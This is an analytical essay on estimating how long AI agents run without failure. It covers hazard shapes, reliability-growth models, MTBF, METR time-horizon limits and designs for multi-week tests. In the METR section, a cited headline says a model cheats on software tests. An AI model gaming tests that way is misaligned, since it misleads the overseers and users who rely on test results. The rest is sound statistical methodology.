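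An early drop in the hazard is common, but frailty can produce it without any run becoming safer. For the flat middle of the curve, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures to chance, since the same model succeeds at a task in one run and strays from the usual route to a solution in another. A step off that route makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. If only the previous step mattered, the risk of straying would soon level off. An agent that strays on 10% of the steps that follow an on-route step would settle at about 13% of all steps. The paper suggests that recovery also gets less likely the further a run strays, which could keep the risk rising for longer.

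The evidence for wear-out is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became erratic in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. Mittal says the hazard accelerates and advises operators to expect less success than a constant hazard predicts. In Mittal's own projections, however, the hazard falls steeply. Success is 42% for 8 steps, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100, so 80% of the runs that get through 30 steps would also get through 100. Mittal derives these figures from a mean reliability of 61% per step, which by itself would give only 2% success at 8 steps, so the projections probably average over models of very different ability.

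### Reliability growth

Developers find faults during testing and fix them, so the failure rate of a service should fall over time. In 1964, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported that the cumulative failure rate of several products fell in a straight line when he plotted it against total test time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA). In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by total test time t is

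N(t) = a·t^b,

and the current failure rate is a·b·t^(b−1). The rate falls if b is below 1. This formula looks like a Weibull hazard, but t is the total test time of a system that developers keep repairing, so b says nothing about how risk changes with the age of a run.

Suppose developers test a service for 1,000 hours and fix each fault they find, and failures occur at hours 10, 40, 100, 250 and 600. The usual estimate of b is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(1,000/tᵢ) over the failure times:

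b = 5/(4.61 + 3.22 + 2.30 + 1.39 + 0.51) = 0.42.

The average MTBF over the test is 1,000/5, or 200 hours. The current MTBF is 200/b, or about 480 hours, because most of the failures came early. If the trend continues, the developers can expect about 1.7 failures in the next 1,000 hours instead of five.

The 95% interval for b is 0.14 to 0.85, so the improvement is probably real. But the current MTBF could be from about 230 to 1,500 hours, and that range would be wider if it allowed for chance in the number of failures.

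The forecast also assumes that the developers keep improving the same system. A new model version is a new system, and test hours from the old one may be of little use in predicting its failures. For example, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 ran a simulated vending business much worse than the previous version had. Developers should start a new growth curve when they change model versions.

Smaller fixes can cause failures too. If an agent forgets to check deliveries, a developer might add a reminder to its instructions, but the reminder then enters the context of every run. In Serval's ledger experiment, repeating the rules before each step led to new errors. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a regression rate to detect such failures, which is the share of previously passing tasks that fail after a change.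 For example, if the number of passing tasks rises from 80 to 84 out of 100, but 8 of the original 80 now fail, the regression rate is 10%.

An agent's regression rate needs a baseline, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing each task, independently on each attempt, will show a regression rate of about 10% even if nobody changes anything. Paduraru and colleagues recommend recording random seeds and tool responses so that developers can replay a failure, but a new model may produce different output from the same inputs. Developers therefore need to run each task several times before and after the change.

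### Whether the measures suit agents

Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition relies on three things that are "presently ill-defined" for agents. The first is a clear notion of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by unsafe means. The second is how often each kind of request will occur, but an agent may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The third is a fixed set of operating conditions, but the software, data and users around an agent keep changing.

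This objection is strong against quoting one MTBF for all of a model's uses, but weaker for a single deployment. The operator of a shop can define failure as 14 days without a sale, record the customers and suppliers the agent deals with, and report an MTBF for those conditions. The figure would need updating when the conditions change, but it would still help the operator decide how often staff should check on the agent.

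Rabanser and colleagues instead use twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly repeatable. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0 in theory. With the five runs per task in the study, it would score 0.2 on average, because five attempts can never split evenly.

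The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general research questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench, and included repeated runs of each task, reworded instructions, changed data formats and random tool failures.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models' stated confidence became closer to their success rates, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Because the study used one scaffold per benchmark and minimized output variation for most models, agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

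One of the twelve measures tracks how much the cost and duration of runs vary, but none tracks how the risk of failure changes during a run. The measures can't show, for example, whether an agent is more likely to fail in its thirtieth hour than in its first. Rabanser and colleagues list how to define survival for runs lasting hours or days as an open question. They leave out availability because they consider it a property of the servers, but an agent stuck in a loop is as useless to its operator as one whose server is down.

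### Papers that use the classical measures

Khanal and colleagues take MTBF and the formula R(t) = e^(−λt) from engineering and replace time with task length. The formula holds only if the hazard is constant, but they also claim that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts.

Paduraru and colleagues define failure precisely, as the first breach of a "contract", a rule that software can check, such as a requirement that the agent verify an action before taking it. But their MTBF formula averages the number of steps until the first breach "or until the episode ends", so it counts a run that never failed as if it had failed at the cut-off. In the earlier example of five runs with three failures, this method gives 106 days, while dividing total time by failures gives 177. If no run fails, their MTBF is just the length of the test, so extending the test from 100 steps to 200 doubles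 it. The result is a restricted mean time to first failure, which is a sound measure if it is labelled as one. They have not yet published any measurements.

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) uses data from a real deployment but reports hardly any failures. The system combines 20 signals, such as response times and tool use, into a health score from 0 to 100 and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. The paper includes survival curves in which agents with higher scores last longer, but labels them a hypothesis. The main text reports two periods of degradation in 15 days, far too few to estimate such curves. In one period, several agents declined almost simultaneously, probably because they shared infrastructure, so counting each agent's decline as a separate failure would overstate the evidence.

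The forecasts were barely more accurate than assuming that the score would not change, with an average error of 1.228 points compared with 1.229. They predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have done as well. Liu, who works for the company named on the paper, acknowledges that the threshold for failure is partly a matter of judgement and that predicting the score is not the same as predicting failure.

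### How much reliability a test can show

Even with a clear definition and good records, testing can establish only modest reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a single failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a system has run for t hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another t hours. The result follows from assuming a constant hazard and treating all rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving u more hours is then

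t/(t + u),

which is one half when u equals t. By this formula, an agent that has worked for 90 days without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 90. Raising that chance to 95% would take 1,710 days without failure, or almost five years, on the same model and scaffold.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including reliability growth models and systems that combine several independently written programs, and concluded that none of it could close the gap. Separately written programs can share mistakes, and so can agents that check each other's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, so an operator can't multiply their individual failure rates to find how often they will all be wrong at once.

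## Extrapolating from short runs to weeks of operation

Operators usually test an agent for a few hours and extrapolate, because they rarely have months to test it before they rely on it. Suppose half of an agent's runs survive 8 hours, and the operator wants it to work for a week, or 168 hours.

| Survival curve | 1 hour | 8 hours | 24 hours | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 92% | 50% | 13% | 1 in 2 million |
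| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 82% | 50% | 26% | 1.3% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 84% | 50% | 29% | 8% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 99% | 50% | 0.2% | effectively zero |

A week is 21 times as long as the test, so a constant hazard gives a survival probability of 0.5^21. For a Weibull curve, the exponent is 21^k, which is 6.2 if k = 0.6 and 441 if k = 2. All of these shapes are plausible, since analysts have fitted k values near 0.6 and 0.8 to METR's success curves, and Zhao's estimates from repeated runs include values around 2.

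If the operator assumes nothing about how the hazard changes with age, the test shows only that the agent has at most a 50% chance of lasting a week, because the probability of survival can't increase over time. The 1-in-2-million figure is a lower limit on that chance if the average hazard since the start never rises with age, and an upper limit if it never falls.

The two middle curves differ by a factor of six at one week but by only two percentage points at one hour. At four hours, they are less than half a point apart. Even if the operator knew the 8-hour figure exactly, telling these curves apart reliably by counting survivors would take about 2,000 one-hour runs or about 55 week-long runs. The week-long runs would take no more total running time, since over 70% of them would fail within the first day.

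The 8-hour figure is also uncertain. If 10 of 20 test runs survive, a 95% interval for the true survival rate is 27% to 73%. Even with a constant hazard, the chance of lasting a week could then range from about 1 in a trillion to 1 in 800.

### Conditions that a short test cannot check

Even the right curve gives an accurate forecast only if the second day's work is like the first day's. An agent that builds a program starts with an empty folder and may have thousands of lines of its own code to maintain a week later. The test tasks may also be easier than the real job. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and that a task's goals can change along the way.

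In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research work than the extrapolations predict. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly than predicted. The data don't come from controlled tests, and staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, but they are still a good reason not to apply a benchmark's survival curve to a different job.

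The definition of failure also has to stay the same between short and long runs. A program can check the result of a short coding test, while customers or managers judge a week of work. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Switching from one standard to the other changes the survival curve even if the agent behaves identically.

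Some hazards appear only after the first 8 hours. Suppose agents' logins expire on day five and half of the agents can't renew them. Every one-week figure in the table would halve, and no test shorter than five days would reveal the problem. An agent that writes 2 gigabytes of logs per hour fills a 200-gigabyte disk at hour 100. An agent's surroundings can also change, such as when a supplier redesigns its website or the company hosting the model replaces it with a new version.

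Operators can make some of these hazards occur early in a short run, but only the ones they have thought of. For example, they can start a test with a nearly full disk and a login that expires within the hour. This shows whether the agent copes with the event, but not whether it would cope after a week of other work.

### Ninety one-day runs or three 30-day runs

Both tests provide up to 90 days of operation, and the short runs can all finish in a day. If the agent's hazard is constant, the two tests are equally useful, because a day early in a run is as informative as a day late in one.

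If no run fails, three 30-day runs and 90 one-day runs both give a 95% lower limit of 37% on 30-day survival. The three long runs require no assumption about the hazard, because if 30-day survival were 37%, all three would survive about 5% of the time (0.37³). The 90 short runs directly show only that one-day survival is at least 96.7%, at the same confidence level. Raising 96.7% to the 30th power gives 37%, but this assumes that every later day is as safe as the first.

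The next table shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. In every row, the agent's true chance of lasting 30 days is 37%.

| Hazard | Expected failures in 90 one-day runs | 30-day survival forecast from those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 11 | 2% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 3 | 37% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 0.1 | 97% |

Extrapolating from short runs makes an agent with a falling hazard look almost useless and one with a rising hazard look almost perfect. Three long runs avoid this bias but give a very imprecise estimate. If the true survival rate is 37%, all three will fail 25% of the time.

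Short runs have an advantage if runs differ in frailty, because each run is one draw from the population, so 90 short runs sample it better than three long ones. They are also the natural choice for an operator who plans to reset the agent every day, provided the test includes the handovers.

### Forecasts at high reliability

Uncertainty about the shape matters even more when the job requires high reliability. *Three hazards under one horizon* (Mahendrakar, 2026) compares three accounts of agent failure: a constant hazard, steps that become more error-prone, and a log-logistic curve. The paper argues that the choice of account barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every high-reliability forecast.

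To see why, suppose the agent in the earlier example has a median life of 8 hours, which doubles every four months while the curve keeps its shape.

| Survival curve | Wait until 50% last a week | Wait until 99% last a week | Median life needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 2 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| Exponential | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 16 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.5 years | 4.2 years | 6 years |
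| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 22 years |

The first column of waiting times is the same for every curve because the median must always grow from 8 hours to 168. The second column depends on the far left end of each curve, where very few runs fail and data are scarcest. The four-month doubling time is only an illustration borrowed from METR's trend in human task time, and nobody has shown that the time agents can run without failing grows at the same rate.

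According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends publishing how success rates vary from task to task over repeated attempts. Very different patterns can produce the same 50% average. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, it would have a 35% chance of succeeding four times in a row at a randomly chosen task. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, the figure would be 6%.

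The horizon for repeated success also depends on how closely runs agree. Based on the average ratios in Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap*, an ordinary 50% horizon of 8 hours would shrink to about 3.4 hours if all four runs had to succeed.

This figure works for an operator who repeatedly gives an agent the same job. It is too optimistic for one who assigns four different jobs, because a task the agent has completed once probably suits it, and a new task may not. With a log-logistic slope of 0.8, an agent with an 8-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing four unrelated tasks only if each takes about one hour. A role that lasts for weeks usually includes both repeated and new tasks.

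Solving a task every time is also much harder than solving it at least once. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds a substantial gap between the two for every model it covers. One success may be enough if an operator can check results and discard bad ones, but an agent managing a company's bank account unsupervised has to succeed every time.

### Where METR's measurements stop

METR's horizons are the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do, but they provide little evidence about weeks of operation. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

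METR runs each task six times, so five tasks yield about 30 runs. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to 30. If an agent always solved three of the five tasks and always failed the other two, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would be 15% to 95%.

More runs of the same tasks would barely help, because METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the length at which it fails half the time. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left the upper limit of its estimate poorly defined. The interval was 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less and that METR must build much longer ones.

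METR released an update with such tasks on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These numbers are third-hand and come without an uncertainty interval, so they are a rough guide at best.

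The new tasks also change what the test measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of them require judgement, and that models did worse on these than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and Zhao's results for the previous set depended heavily on whether human times were measured or estimated.

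These figures all measure human task time, not the agent's running time. An agent that works 8.5 times as fast as a person would finish a person's 40-hour week of work in less than five hours, so it could have a one-week horizon without having run overnight.

Limited access time for new models also restricts how long tests can run. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. Two weeks is enough for many short runs or a few long ones, but not for a month-long run.

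### Reports of multi-day work

Developers sometimes publish examples of agents that work for days. In July 2026, agents completed a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. They used about 50 workflows under an engineer's supervision.

The project lasted 11 days, but every run may have been shorter. If the 50 workflows had followed one another without a break, they would have averaged about five hours each. If they overlapped, some could have been much longer. To estimate a hazard, an analyst would need the start and end times of every workflow and the reason each one stopped.

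Supervision also makes the result harder to interpret, because the engineer could repair failures that would have ended an unattended run. Even on tasks that would take a person only 4 to 8 hours, OpenAI's staff intervened in over half of the successful ones. The Bun port is good evidence that agents and an engineer can complete a large project together, but estimating how long the agents would have lasted alone would require a record of each intervention and some idea of what would have happened without it.

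The other problem is selection, since companies may report only their most successful runs. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a messaging app similar to Slack. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of only 8 hours would last 30 hours in about one attempt in 13. A company that tried a few dozen times would probably have at least one such run to report.

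For longer runs, the number of attempts matters even more. The table shows the chance that at least one run lasts a week, using the curves from the first table.

| Survival curve | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 24% | 93% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 81% | almost 100% |

One unaided week-long run would therefore be strong evidence against a constant hazard if other tests had already shown that the agent's half-life was 8 hours. It would be much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two curves unless the developer also disclosed the number of attempts. A customer couldn't use it to predict how the next run would go.

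Backlund and Petersson avoided the selection problem by reporting every run of their vending agents, but those runs covered months of simulated time in five to ten real hours. No published trial appears to have followed a large group of agents through several days of real operation and reported how each run ended.

### A test as long as the job

A better test would give agents the same work for different lengths of time. If an operator wants an agent to handle a shop's orders for four weeks, they could prepare 60 runs with the same kind of orders and randomly assign 20 to last one day, 20 a week and 20 four weeks.

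The operator would first compare how often each group fails on day one. If the rates are similar, the first day of a four-week job is probably about as risky as a one-day job, and the operator can combine the groups to estimate the early hazard. If the four-week runs fail more often on their first day, long jobs are harder from the beginning.

Running identical orders repeatedly would help separate frailty from changes within a run. Zhao also suggests planting errors in some runs to see whether agents recover from them or make more errors as a result.

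The operator should stagger start dates. If every run starts on a Monday, an outage on Thursday looks like a rise in the hazard on day four. If start dates differ, the outage hits runs of many ages, and the analyst can see that the date caused the failures. The operator should also keep the model and scaffold fixed, define failure in advance, log all human help, and publish the result of every run, including those stopped early.

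The required number of full-length runs depends on the reliability the operator wants to show. With no failures and no assumption about the hazard, 95% confidence requires the following:

| Four-week survival to be shown | Four-week runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

These runs can happen in parallel, so the test needs a lot of computing but only four weeks of calendar time. The numbers in the table are based on independent failures, but runs that share a server or a supplier can fail together.

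An operator who can't wait four weeks can deploy agents sooner and keep several test runs that are always older than any run in service. Problems that appear with age, such as a login expiring on day five or a disk filling up on day twelve, then happen in a test run first. This doesn't protect against events tied to a date, such as a supplier launching a new website, because they affect every run at the same time.
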